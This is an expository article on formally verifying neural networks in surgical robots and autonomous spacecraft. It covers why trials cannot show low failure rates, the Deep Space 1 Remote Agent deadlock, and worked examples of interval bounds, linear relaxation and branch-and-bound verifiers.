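# Formal verification of neural networks in surgical robotics and autonomous spacecraft: barriers to adoption

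## Neural networks in surgical robots and spacecraft, and what a proof about them says

Formal verification of a neural network is a mathematical proof that the network meets a stated requirement for every input in a stated range. Chip makers have long used such proofs on circuit designs, and programmers have proved compilers and operating-system kernels correct. Neural networks are a newer and more difficult target because their behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Engineers who build surgical robots and spacecraft have good reason to want these proofs, because one wrong command can injure a patient or end a mission, and no set of trials covers every situation the machine may meet. Yet they rarely use them, and it is unclear how much of this is due to the computation the proofs require and how much to other causes.

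### What a neural network computes

A network is a function arranged in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, adds a constant to each sum and passes every result through a simple fixed function; the new list is the input of the next layer. The commonest of these fixed functions is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which passes positive values unchanged and turns negative values into zero. A single unit with weights 2 and −1 and constant 0.5, given the inputs 1 and 3, computes 2 − 3 + 0.5 = −0.5, so its output is 0. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write the step for a whole layer as

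$$z_i = \sigma_i(W_i z_{i-1} + b_i)$$

where $z_{i-1}$ is the list coming in, $W_i$ holds the weights, $b_i$ the constants, and $\sigma_i$ is the ReLU or a similar function. Training is the automatic adjustment of the weights and constants until the outputs fit a set of examples, or until the resulting behaviour earns a high score. A trained network whose numbers no longer change is an ordinary formula, only a very long one, which is why anyone can hope to prove things about it at all.

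A learned component is any part of a system whose behaviour comes from training. In robots and spacecraft, it is usually a perception network or a policy. A perception network turns camera or other sensor data into an estimate of what is there, such as the outline of an instrument or a patch of loose sand. A policy maps what the machine observes to its next action. Policies tend to be easier to prove things about, partly because they are often smaller and partly because people can specify what a policy must not do. A policy that moves an instrument tip may take eight numbers as input, while a camera image can hold hundreds of thousands. Nobody has a formula that picks out exactly the images that show a blood vessel.

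### Surgical robots: mostly steered by hand

Most surgical robots in use do not choose their own movements. With the da Vinci system, a widely used platform for keyhole surgery, the surgeon sits at a console and controls every movement of the arms. Researchers rate a robot's autonomy on a scale from 0 to 5, which *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* relates to IEC/TR 60601-4-1, an international technical report on medical equipment with a degree of autonomy. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) applied levels 1 to 5 to the 49 surgical robots they found that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared from 2015 to 2023. The table's descriptions of the upper levels, which none of those robots reached, follow the wording of *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*.

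| Level | Usual name | What the robot does | Robots in the FDA count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No autonomy | Nothing by itself | Outside the count |
| 1 | Robot assistance | Moves under the surgeon's continuous control | 42 |
| 2 | Task autonomy | Carries out preprogrammed actions for one specific task | 4 |
| 3 | Conditional autonomy | Generates a plan for the individual patient, which the surgeon reviews | 3 |
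| 4 | High autonomy | Carries out complete procedures with minimal human intervention | 0 |
| 5 | Full autonomy | Operates with no human involvement | 0 |

The boundaries between levels are less clear than they appear in the table. Lee and colleagues put TSolution One, a robot that mills bone for knee and hip implants while the surgeon watches, at Level 3. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, call both autonomous bone milling and laser eye surgery Level 4 actions. More importantly for verification, they say this kind of autonomy is programmed rather than learned. A robot's level therefore doesn't show whether it contains a neural network, since a robot can remove bone by itself without one, and a robot that a surgeon steers throughout may have one.

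FDA records roughly match that second arrangement. Two of the 49 robots had machine-learning features in their FDA submissions. According to Lee and colleagues, these features help with registering the patient's position, controlling the endoscope camera and taking digital 3D measurements. Manufacturers advertised machine learning in three other robots whose FDA summaries do not mention it. As far as the public record shows, the learned components in cleared robots mostly help to locate and measure things.

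Policies that choose instrument motions are still at the research stage. Many come from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, usually in simulation, and receives a numerical reward for good results. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* (Shahid, Fatima and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 220 studies of this and related kinds of training, on tasks such as suctioning blood, pulling tissue aside, cutting, and steering a guidewire through a vessel. Most of the evidence came from simulation. The review found no report of a reinforcement-learning policy operating autonomously inside a living patient, and found formal verification, explicit safety constraints and evaluation along regulatory lines in fewer than 3% of the applied studies.

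Some laboratory robots combine perception and control. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University presented one called SRT-H in July 2025, which they had trained on videos of operations to recognise anatomy and select its own movements. HuffPost's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στο χειρουργείο*, a Greek news report, describes eight successes in eight trials on a 17-step phase of gallbladder removal. The trials used animal tissue outside the body.

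### Spacecraft: acting before Earth can answer

The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which the California Institute of Technology runs for NASA, builds and operates robotic spacecraft, including NASA's Mars rovers. These spacecraft cannot rely on a human operator as a surgical robot can. A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to travel one way between Earth and Mars, depending on the planets' positions. If a driver on Earth sees a hazard in a rover's picture and immediately sends a command to stop, the command reaches the rover at least six minutes after the picture was taken.

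*Advancing the Scientific Frontier with Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Amini, Azari and colleagues, 2020), a white paper written mostly at JPL, gives a general rule for when a spacecraft has to act by itself. It must do so when the situation around it changes faster than a full command cycle (sending data down, analysis and planning on the ground, and sending commands up) and operators cannot predict events well enough to plan for them in advance. Distance, weak signals and long periods without a link to Earth all add to the delay. A proposed Mercury lander, for example, would work through a night with six weeks of no ground contact.

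NASA missions already carry autonomous functions for such cases. The Deep Impact mission used onboard navigation to steer an impactor into a comet about 7 km across at 10 km/s, because nobody could determine the comet's exact size, shape and orbit from the ground beforehand. On the Curiosity rover, software that selects targets for a laser instrument hit the preferred kind of rock over 93% of the time, compared with 24% for blind pointing. But here too, an autonomous function is not necessarily a neural network. Amini and colleagues remark that engineers could trust Deep Impact's navigation because they could model and supervise its decisions sufficiently well. That is much harder to do for a network with thousands of trained weights.

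Learned components could be used in several parts of a spacecraft. On a rover, one network can label the ground in camera images as sand, gravel or bedrock, and another can rank candidate paths so that the onboard planner examines the most promising ones first. On an orbiting craft, a learned control policy can command thrust or turn the craft to change its attitude, the direction in which it points. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-year US Air Force Research Laboratory program that studied such policies. The program's networks steer one satellite around another to inspect it or dock with it. The mission was hypothetical, and the program evaluated the networks in simulation and in laboratories on the ground. The paper lists neural-network control of a vehicle's motion among the features that set the program apart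 from earlier space autonomy work, so such control is still unusual, even as a proposal.

### Proof as against testing and simulation

Engineers test a network by running it on chosen inputs and checking each output. In simulation, they run it inside a computer model of the machine and its surroundings. Both methods show how the network behaves only in the cases that were run, whereas a proof covers every input in a given range, including those nobody thought to try.

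A toy network with one input and three ReLUs is enough to show the difference:

$$f(x) = 100\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.40) - 200\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.41) + 100\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.42)$$

Suppose the network's output must stay below 0.5 for every $x$ between 0 and 1. A tester who tries 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 gets an output of exactly 0 each time, but at $x = 0.41$ the output is 1. The graph is flat except for a spike 0.02 wide that lies between two test points. Finer spacing would find this spike, but with eight inputs instead of one, even eleven values per input would require over 200 million tests.

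The requirement in the example is a property: a precise statement, over a range of inputs, of what must hold. Liu and colleagues give the general form as

$$x \in \mathcal{X} \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) \in \mathcal{Y}$$

The property is that every input in $\mathcal{X}$ produces an output in $\mathcal{Y}$. An input in $\mathcal{X}$ whose output falls outside $\mathcal{Y}$, such as 0.41 here, is a counterexample, and a single one refutes the property.

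A verifier is a program that tries to prove or disprove such a statement. It is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. A verifier can be sound without being complete. For example, the toy network's output peaks at 1, so it never exceeds 2. But a crude verifier that works out the range of each ReLU separately and adds up the worst cases can establish only that the output is at most 118, so it has to return "unknown" when asked whether the output can exceed 2. All the methods that Liu and colleagues survey are sound, but some give up completeness to run faster. In a safety case, incompleteness is more tolerable than unsoundness, because an "unknown" causes delay, while a false proof could lead to a patient's death.

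### One property from each field

Pore, Corsi and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction*, trained a policy to move a simulated da Vinci arm towards a kidney tumour and lift away the fat that covers it. The inputs are the state of the gripper, the position of the instrument tip, the position of the target and the distance between the two. The actions move the tip 0.5 mm forward or backward along an axis, or leave it where it is. One danger is that the tip strays sideways into the ribs or the spine. A suitable property, in words, is that the policy never tells a tip left of a boundary to move further left. With $p_x$ for the tip's position from left to right, $b$ for the boundary, $S$ for the range of inputs and $y_a(s)$ for the score that the network assigns to action $a$ on input $s$, it becomes

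$$\text{for all } s \in S:\quad p_x \le b \;\Rightarrow\; y_{\text{left}}(s) < \max_{a \neq \text{left}} y_a(s)$$

In other words, some other action always scores higher than "left". The formula matches the property as worded only if the robot always takes the highest-scoring action. Pore and colleagues mention that their policy selects actions with some randomness, so it can still occasionally pick a low-scoring one. The proof also assumes that the tip's position and the anatomy from preoperative scans are correct. If either is wrong, the property can hold while the instrument touches bone.

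This is an open-loop property, meaning that it concerns the network's output at a single step. The simulated arm is simple enough that the property also limits its motion over many steps. If the arm moves exactly as commanded, a tip that starts to the right of the boundary can cross it by at most 0.5 mm, and no later command takes it further.

A spacecraft has momentum, and there the argument breaks down. Among the safety rules in the Air Force program is one that the moving satellite must slow down as it nears the other. In a simplified version, a spacecraft within distance $d$ of another never exceeds the speed $v_{\max}$:

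$$\text{for all } x_0 \in I \text{ and all } t = 0, \dots, T:\quad \lVert p_t \rVert \le d \;\Rightarrow\; \lVert v_t \rVert \le v_{\max}$$

Here $I$ is the set of possible starting states, $p_t$ and $v_t$ are the position and velocity relative to the other craft at step $t$, and $T$ is the last step considered. The network's output, a thrust, enters the formula only indirectly, through the equation of motion $x_{t+1} = F(x_t, u(x_t))$, where $x_t$ is the state (position and velocity together), $u$ is the policy, and $F$ is the physics that determines the next state. A policy may command full braking at every step inside the distance $d$ and still break the rule because the craft came in too fast to slow down in time.

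Such a statement is a closed-loop property, meaning it describes the motion that results when the network and machine act on each other over time. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) contrasts an image classifier that must give the right label despite noise (open-loop) with a network that must keep a car at a safe distance over some period (closed-loop). *Closing the Loop* (2026) distinguishes between requiring every possible closed-loop trajectory to avoid unsafe states at each step and requiring every trajectory to reach a goal. Hobbs and colleagues use the older terms safety (something bad never happens) and liveness (something good eventually happens). A docking policy needs both, since a satellite that never moved would meet the safety requirement without ever docking.

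A closed-loop proof depends on the model $F$. If the real thrusters are weaker than those in the model, the proof is still mathematically valid, but it doesn't apply to the real craft. Engineers can allow for this by proving the property for a range of disturbances as well as a range of starting states, which makes the result more useful but gives the verifier more cases to check.

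## Why testing is not enough for surgery and deep space

Engineers who lack a proof rely on trials, so the case for proof depends on how much a run of successful trials can establish. Suppose a policy fails with probability $p$ in each trial, and the trials are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the next. The chance that all $n$ trials succeed is then $(1-p)^n$. By the usual convention, statisticians reject any value of $p$ that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest value that survives, the 95% upper limit, satisfies

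$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$, so the limit is about $3/n$. A thousand trials without a failure therefore show only that the policy fails less than about 0.3% of the time. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the trials can't establish that. A single failure raises the limit to about $4.7/n$. If the engineers then retrain the network to remove the fault, strictly speaking they have to start the count again from zero, because the network is a different one.

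Nobody expects human surgeons to injure only one patient in a million. If they seriously injured one patient in 300 during some procedure, 900 operations without a serious injury would be enough to show that a robot was no worse. The one-in-a-million rate matters for individual actions, because a policy makes many decisions in each operation. If it acts 10,000 times, and each action independently has a one-in-a-million chance of causing an injury, it injures about 1% of its patients.

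Three million trials are feasible in simulation. If each run takes a minute, a thousand processors can finish them in about two days. But the limit applies only to the conditions of the trials, so they have to include the situations that occur in real use, in roughly the same proportions. If blood covers the camera in one operation out of 50 and the simulator has no blood in it, 3 million runs without a failure give no evidence about those operations. The trials may also not be independent. If the aim is to test how the robot copes with unfamiliar anatomy, a thousand runs on ten organs are closer to ten trials than to a thousand.

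Developers of conventional safety-critical software also check which parts of the program their tests exercise. *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, a paper by Goodloe from NASA's Langley Research Center, describes the rule for the most critical aircraft software: tests must exercise every entry and exit point, every outcome of every decision, and every outcome of each condition within a decision. These tests force the program through the branches that programmers wrote. The nearest equivalent for a neural network is to choose inputs that activate every unit, which Goodloe considers easy to achieve and not very meaningful. In the toy network with the hidden spike, for example, all three ReLUs are off at $x = 0$ and on at $x = 1$. Tests at these two points cover every unit in both states, but the output is 0 each time, so they miss the spike at 0.41.

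### Surgery: few trials, and patients who differ

SRT-H, the Johns Hopkins robot, completed all eight of its gallbladder trials, which is an impressive demonstration but weak evidence of reliability. Solving the equation exactly for $n = 8$ gives a 95% upper confidence limit of 31% on the failure rate, and that figure applies only to animal tissue outside the body, which doesn't bleed or move with breathing.

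More trials on patients would give better evidence, but they carry a risk of injury that testing in other fields does not. To show a failure rate below 0.1%, surgeons would need 3,000 operations without a failure, using a policy whose failure rate was still unknown. If the true rate were one in 300, they could expect about ten failures over that many operations. Some would be harmless and a surgeon could repair others, but a cut nerve may never heal. No ethics committee would approve these trials just to collect statistics.

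Researchers can reduce the risk by moving in stages from simulation to animal tissue and then to patients, with a surgeon ready to take over. But the results then reflect the performance of the robot and the surgeon together. To evaluate the robot's policy alone, someone has to judge after each intervention whether the robot would have caused harm, and if a cautious surgeon intervenes early, that remains unknown.

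Patients also differ in the size and position of their organs, the branching of their vessels, and the scars left by earlier operations, and no trial can cover all of this variation. A proof can in principle cover a whole range of tip and target positions at once, as in the tissue-retraction study. Surgery most needs proof for variation in anatomy, but this is also the hardest part of the problem to state precisely, because nobody has a formula for all the shapes and stiffnesses that living tissue can take.

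### Space: one craft in an unfamiliar place

A deep-space craft is usually the only one of its kind. Engineers can send it new software, but they cannot replace a broken wheel or refill a tank after a wrong manoeuvre. Testing on the ground is also limited. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) reports that engineers on Deep Space 1, a NASA technology mission, could run only ten tests in four weeks on one of the mission's high-fidelity testbeds, which joined flight computers to spare flight hardware. Ten tests without a failure leave a 95% upper confidence limit of 26% on the failure rate. At the same pace, a thousand tests would take nearly eight years, and 3 million would take about 23,000 years.

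The team therefore ran most of its tests on cheaper computers with simulators, some of them faster than real time. But some of the simulated conditions were wrong. Tests of the planning software assumed that the craft would need at most 20 minutes to turn, while actual turns could take over an hour, which strained the planner in ways its testers had not considered. These errors concerned the team's own spacecraft, and the ground on another world is much harder to know in advance. Amini and colleagues list irregular shape and gravity and unknown soil properties among the reasons why approaches to unexplored bodies need autonomy, but these are also reasons why tests may not resemble the mission.

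In *Autonomica*, JPL researchers Elaasar, Havelund and colleagues (2024) observe that autonomy is wanted precisely where a mission's circumstances vary widely, and that this variation calls for very many tests. Their remedy is better testing. Their software generates test cases automatically, searches for those that lead to failure, and looks for regions of the parameter space without failures. They applied it to prototype software for Endurance, a proposed rover mission. This approach makes much better use of the available test runs, but a region where the search finds no failure may still contain one.

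Chien (2022), also at JPL, comes closer to an argument for proof in *Formal Methods for Trusted Space Autonomy*. He argues that testing will not keep up as autonomous systems grow more complex, because the number of test cases explodes. He also cites measurements of the defects that remain in software after release. Even the space shuttle's heavily checked avionics had 0.1 defects per thousand lines of code, while a broader survey found 1.4. The planner for the Perseverance rover has about 56,000 lines, so the shuttle's rate would leave between five and six defects in it, and the survey's rate nearly 80. These rates are averages from other projects and can't establish how many defects the planner has, but they suggest that careful testing of a large program normally leaves some defects in place.

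It doesn't follow that proof is the missing ingredient in spacecraft autonomy. Amini and colleagues give three barriers to its routine use, and most of what they describe is institutional:

- Autonomy affects the design, operation and staffing of the whole spacecraft. NASA's usual scale of technical readiness suits detectors and propulsion systems, whose operating conditions engineers can readily model in a laboratory. It does not suit autonomy, which missions cannot adopt bit by bit.
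- Mission teams see autonomy as a risk even where it could reduce risk. Competition for funding pushes proposers towards heritage solutions, meaning equipment and methods that have already flown.
- NASA's directorates for science, technology and human exploration have little direct incentive to coordinate, so progress stays fragmented.

A proof might reduce the perceived risk if the people who select missions understood it and believed its assumptions. It would not change how money is divided between directorates. Amini and colleagues ask for research on verification methods, along with testbeds, common standards, cost incentives and firm deadlines for including autonomy in missions. They work on such systems and are appealing for investment, so we should expect them to blame the institution rather than the technology. Still, they cite functions that worked in flight but that later missions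 did not adopt, and it is hard to explain this by a lack of evidence alone.

### The Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

The best-known case for formal methods in deep space is the Remote Agent, a program with no neural network. NASA's Ames Research Center and JPL built it to run a spacecraft from high-level goals. A planner produced a schedule, an executive issued commands to carry it out, and a third component diagnosed faults. In May 1999, the Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1.

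In *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, Havelund, Lowry and colleagues describe how a group at Ames had examined part of the executive two years earlier with a model checker called SPIN. A model checker explores every state that a finite model of a program can reach and reports any path that violates a stated property. It is particularly useful for programs that run several tasks at once, because the outcome can depend on which task moves first. One property was that a task must release all its locks (its temporary claims on parts of the spacecraft) before it ends. Another was that the program must eventually terminate a task if a condition the task relies on stops holding.

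The group spent 12 person-weeks translating about 3,000 lines of code into a 500-line model. Checking took about another week, though each run needed only half a second to 20 seconds of computer time. They found five errors, four of them serious. In one, a monitoring task checked for changes and went to sleep if it found none. If a change arrived after the check but before the sleep, the task went to sleep anyway and did not respond to it. The group suggested making the check and the sleep a single step that no other task could interrupt.

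The Remote Agent took over the spacecraft at 11:04 on a Monday morning. By about 7:00 the next day, the ground team could see that it had not given the planned order to stop the ion engine. Two tasks in the executive were each waiting for a signal that only the other could send, a condition called deadlock. The same gap between check and sleep had caused the error, in a different part of the code. The error had not shown up in over 300 hours of system-level testing on JPL's flight testbed. Nayak and colleagues report that the tasks had run through the same race thousands of times on the ground without deadlocking.

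That record illustrates the $3/n$ rule and its main condition. If "thousands" meant 3,000, the upper limit was about 0.1% per race, but only under the timing conditions of the ground computers. Havelund and colleagues explain that the timing of concurrent tasks is very sensitive to the operating environment, and that the testers had not anticipated the conditions in flight. The failure may also have been bad luck, but even then the limit from the ground did not fully apply to the spacecraft.

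The spacecraft was in no apparent danger, and the team identified the cause by that afternoon. They wrote a fix, but the mission declined to send it up because it had not been tested enough and the error seemed unlikely to recur. A new six-hour run on the Friday, without the fix, completed the remaining 30% of the experiment's objectives. Over the following weekend, the Ames group examined the code without being told where the fault was, and produced the deadlock using another model checker, Java PathFinder.

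This was a real success, but it is easy to overstate. The 1997 group never checked the code that failed, because the Remote Agent's programmers wrote it afterwards. The group was evaluating the method and lacked the resources to cover the entire executive. In the weekend exercise, people first spotted the suspicious lines by reading the code, partly because they remembered the earlier error, and then used the tool to confirm their suspicion. Ordinary testing also found far more bugs. Nayak and colleagues put the number at over 800 in six months, and Havelund and colleagues at 100 to 200 in 18 months. The 1997 analysis was also not a proof about the actual program, because the group simplified the code informally and acknowledges that this may have removed errors.

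The case applies only partly to neural networks. It shows that a rare failure can go undetected through extensive testing and then appear within a day of real use, and networks can have such failures too. But a fixed network doesn't have this kind of failure, because it computes the same formula whatever order other tasks run in. Its rare failures are more like the spike, small regions of input where the output is wrong. When a model checker finds a race, a programmer can see the missing step and add it, but a counterexample from a network is only a list of numbers, with no faulty line to correct, and retraining may move the fault elsewhere.

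A trained network is easier to verify in one respect, because a verifier can read it directly. This removes most of the 12 person-weeks of translation, which could introduce or hide errors. But the verifier must do a much larger search over continuous inputs, and the seconds that SPIN needed on a model of a few hundred lines don't indicate how long that search would take.

### What a proof leaves out

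A proof covers only the property that engineers specify and the model they assume. Missing properties are a serious problem for neural networks in particular. Goodloe points out that developers often choose machine learning because they do not know how to specify the system they want. He asks what would count as a specification of a hummingbird, given many gigabytes of pictures. He sees better prospects in tasks such as aircraft collision avoidance, where engineers already know how to build conventional systems and so can define a correct answer. Chien similarly complains that specifications for space software take great effort to write, may be wrong, and would themselves need checking.

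Testing, like verification, needs a requirement, because somebody has to decide whether each run passed. But people judging a test can also notice failures that the requirement omits. A surgeon who watches a robot tear tissue will object even if no document mentions tearing, whereas a verifier checks only the formula. The Deep Space 1 team used this kind of judgement when it asked subsystem engineers to review the Remote Agent's commands from the planned runs.

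Testing in simulation depends on an assumed model just as proof does, because a simulator is itself a model. The 20-minute turns in the planner tests would have misled a verifier no more than they misled the testers. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) write in the workshop report *Assured Autonomy* that any argument for a system's safety is useful only in its intended context, including its assumptions about the environment and possible faults. Tests on real hardware partly avoid this limit, because a weak thruster will be weak on the test stand even if nobody thought to model it.

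A proof doesn't remove the need for such tests, but it can make them more manageable. Suppose engineers prove that a docking policy keeps to its speed limit as long as each thruster delivers between 95% and 105% of the commanded force. Instead of running millions of docking trials to look for a rare bad decision within that range, they can measure directly whether the thrusters stay within it. A few hundred firings may be enough to show this for a healthy thruster. But a valve that sticks once in 100,000 firings would break the proof's assumption, and ruling out such a fault by testing alone would still take about 300,000 firings without a failure.

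## Theory: how a verifier works and why its cost grows

A verifier proves an open-loop property by computing with whole ranges of inputs, because there are infinitely many inputs and it can't test each one. This is quick but imprecise, and most of the computation in verification goes into recovering the lost precision.

### Interval bounds

Take a network with one input $x$ between −1 and 1, two ReLUs and one output:

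$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2$$

When $x$ is positive, $h_1$ equals $x$ and $h_2$ is zero. When $x$ is negative, $h_1$ is zero and $h_2$ equals $-x$. The output $y$ is therefore the distance of $x$ from zero, and its true range is 0 to 1. Suppose the property to verify is that $y$ is at most 1.5. The property is true, but a verifier has to establish it by calculation.

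The method that takes the least computation is interval bound propagation, which computes lower and upper bounds on each value, layer by layer. The ReLU inputs, $x$ and $-x$, both lie between −1 and 1, so the outputs $h_1$ and $h_2$ both lie between 0 and 1. Adding these ranges puts $y$ between 0 and 2. The bounds are correct but too wide to settle whether $y$ can exceed 1.5, because they allow $h_1$ and $h_2$ to both be 1, which would require $x$ to be 1 and −1 at the same time.

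Cutting the input range at $x = 0$ solves the problem:

| Range of $x$ | Range of $h_1$ | Range of $h_2$ | Range of $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

On each half, $y$ is at most 1, and the halves cover every allowed input, so the property holds. The cut works because neither ReLU's input changes sign within a half. A ReLU whose input can't be negative outputs it unchanged, and one whose input can't be positive always outputs zero. A ReLU is undecided when its computed input range includes both signs. Once every ReLU is decided, the network is a linear function of its inputs, and the largest value of a linear function over a box is easy to compute exactly.

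In a larger network, the verifier has to watch the signs of the weights, because a negative weight turns the upper limit of an input into a lower limit on the sum. If the values entering a layer lie between $l_j$ and $u_j$, the sum for unit $i$ lies between

$$L_i = \sum_j \left(W_{ij}^{+}\, l_j + W_{ij}^{-}\, u_j\right) + b_i \quad\text{and}\quad U_i = \sum_j \left(W_{ij}^{+}\, u_j + W_{ij}^{-}\, l_j\right) + b_i$$

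where $W_{ij}^{+}$ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise, and $W_{ij}^{-}$ is the weight if it is negative and zero otherwise. According to *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025), interval versions of such matrix operations cost at most four times as much as the ordinary ones. A network that gives its answer in a millisecond therefore needs only a few milliseconds for its interval bounds. But the imprecision accumulates. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) explains that interval arithmetic ignores dependencies between values, and that each layer then starts from limits that are already too wide.

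### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation keeps some of the dependency that intervals lose. Suppose the input $z$ of an undecided ReLU lies between $l$ (negative) and $u$ (positive), and call its output $h$. The graph of the ReLU is flat up to zero and then rises. The verifier replaces this bent line with the triangle around it:

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}$$

The last inequality bounds the graph from above by the straight line joining its two ends. In the example, it gives $h_1 \le (x+1)/2$ and $h_2 \le (1-x)/2$. When the verifier adds these, $x$ cancels out, leaving $y \le 1$. This proves the property without any cut, because the lines preserve the fact that $h_1$ rises with $x$ while $h_2$ falls. *Position* (2025), a critique of how researchers use such guarantees, describes these relaxations as typically tighter than interval bounds, and interval bounds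 as more general.

Relaxation doesn't always succeed on its own. The toy network with a hidden spike, described earlier, has an output that peaks at 1:

$$f(x) = 100\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.40) - 200\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.41) + 100\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.42)$$

The earlier limit of 118, for $x$ between 0 and 1, came from interval bounds. Linear relaxation puts a line above each of the two ReLUs with positive weights and uses the lower edges of the triangle for the one with the negative weight:

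$$f(x) \le 60x + 58x - 200\max(0,\; x - 0.41)$$

The right-hand side is largest at $x = 0.41$, where it is about 48.4. This bound is much tighter than 118, but it still doesn't show that $f$ never exceeds 2. The method is sound because the triangle contains the true graph, but incomplete because the triangle also contains points the network can never produce.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound turns such imprecise bounds into a complete method. It splits an undecided problem into smaller cases and bounds each one, and it repeats this until all of them are settled. For the claim that $f$ never exceeds 2, it can proceed as follows:

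1. The verifier bounds the whole problem. The result, 48.4, is above 2, so the claim is undecided.
2. It picks an undecided ReLU, here the first one, and makes two cases: off ($x \le 0.40$) and on ($x \ge 0.40$).
3. In the "off" case, the other two ReLUs must be off as well, so $f = 0$.
4. In the "on" case, the first ReLU is exactly $x - 0.40$. The input of the third ReLU now starts at −0.02 instead of −0.42, which brings the line above it much closer to the true graph. The new bound on $f$ is about 1.97.
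5. Both cases are below 2, so the claim is proved.

Three ReLUs have eight combinations of on and off, but the verifier needed to check only two cases. If either case had stayed undecided, the verifier would have split it on another ReLU. At worst, it keeps splitting until every ReLU is fixed as on or off. An exact calculation then gives either a proof or a counterexample, so the method always finishes.

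The same calculation can find errors. Suppose the requirement is again that the output stays below 0.5, which held in all eleven evenly spaced tests. The relaxed bound reaches its maximum at $x = 0.41$. A verifier that runs the real network at this point gets an output of 1, so it finds a counterexample before making any splits.

The number of cases depends heavily on the quality of the bounds. A verifier that uses only interval bounds and cuts the input range into pieces gets a bound of $200w$ on a piece of width $w$ anywhere above 0.42. To prove that $f$ stays at or below 2, it must use pieces no wider than 0.01, so the proof takes 59 cases instead of two. Better bounds take longer to compute, so a verifier's designer has to choose between many quick cases and fewer slow ones.

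### Encoding the network for a general solver

Engineers can also hand the problem to an existing solver. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver takes a logical formula about numbers and determines whether any values make it true. To prove a property, engineers ask for a violation. In the example with two ReLUs, the formula states that $x$ lies between −1 and 1, that the equations of the network hold, and that $y > 1.5$. If the solver finds suitable values, they are a counterexample. If it establishes that there are none, the property holds. Each ReLU enters the formula as a choice:

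$$(z \ge 0 \text{ and } h = z) \quad\text{or}\quad (z \le 0 \text{ and } h = 0)$$

With two ReLUs there are four combinations. If both are on, $x = 0$ and $y = 0$; if only one is on, $y$ is at most 1; if both are off, $y = 0$. All of these contradict $y > 1.5$. Each combination is a set of linear inequalities, which solvers handle quickly, but the number of combinations makes the problem difficult. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (Kuper, Katz and colleagues, 2018) attributes the exponential growth to these either-or choices, one for every ReLU.

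A mixed-integer encoding expresses the choice as a variable $a$ that must be 0 or 1:

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le u\,a, \qquad h \le z - l\,(1-a)$$

Setting $a = 1$ forces $h = z$, and setting $a = 0$ forces $h = 0$. The solver then looks for the largest possible $y$. It usually starts by letting each $a$ take any value between 0 and 1, which gives exactly the triangle of the linear relaxation, and then fixes one $a$ after another. A mixed-integer solver therefore runs its own branch and bound. It needs the limits $l$ and $u$ for every ReLU, and according to *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, weak limits make the starting relaxation significantly weaker. The solver can tighten the limits by solving a separate optimisation problem for each one, but this adds computation before the main search begins.

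| Method | Complete? | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bound propagation | No | A few times that of running the network once |
| Linear relaxation | No | Higher, but grows only polynomially with the size of the network |
| SMT or mixed-integer encoding | Yes | Up to $2^n$ linear problems for $n$ undecided ReLUs |
| Branch and bound on ReLUs | Yes, if it solves fully decided cases exactly | Up to $2^n$ cases |
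| Branch and bound on inputs alone | Not if the output can just reach the limit | Grows exponentially with the number of inputs |

In the last row, a verifier that uses interval bounds and cuts only the input range may never prove that the spike network stays at or below 1. On a piece that runs from 0.41 to slightly above it, the bound is slightly more than 1, however narrow the piece is.

Today's leading verifiers combine these methods. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) describes the usual design as a convex relaxation, such as the triangle, inside a branch-and-bound search. Verifiers built this way are complete, but their worst-case running time is still exponential.

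### Two kinds of growth

Every undecided ReLU can double the number of cases. Ten give up to 1,024 cases, and 300 give up to about $2 \times 10^{90}$, far more than any computer could work through. The number of undecided ReLUs depends on the width of the input range as well as the size of the network. A large network over a tiny range, where almost no ReLU changes state, can be easier to verify than a small network over the whole range of situations that a robot might meet.

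Splitting the inputs leads to a different kind of growth, which depends on the number of inputs. If a policy has seven inputs and the verifier cuts each into ten slices, it has 10 million boxes to bound. At a thousand boxes a second, that takes less than three hours. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, however, has 150,528 inputs, because each pixel has three colour values. Even if the verifier only cuts each input in half, the number of boxes has more than 45,000 digits.

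Input splitting is therefore practical for many policies but impractical for networks that take camera images. For those, a verifier has to split on ReLUs, and it has a realistic chance of succeeding only if the range of images is narrow enough to leave few ReLUs undecided. This is one reason so many published proofs about image networks concern tiny changes to a single image.

### The problem is NP-complete

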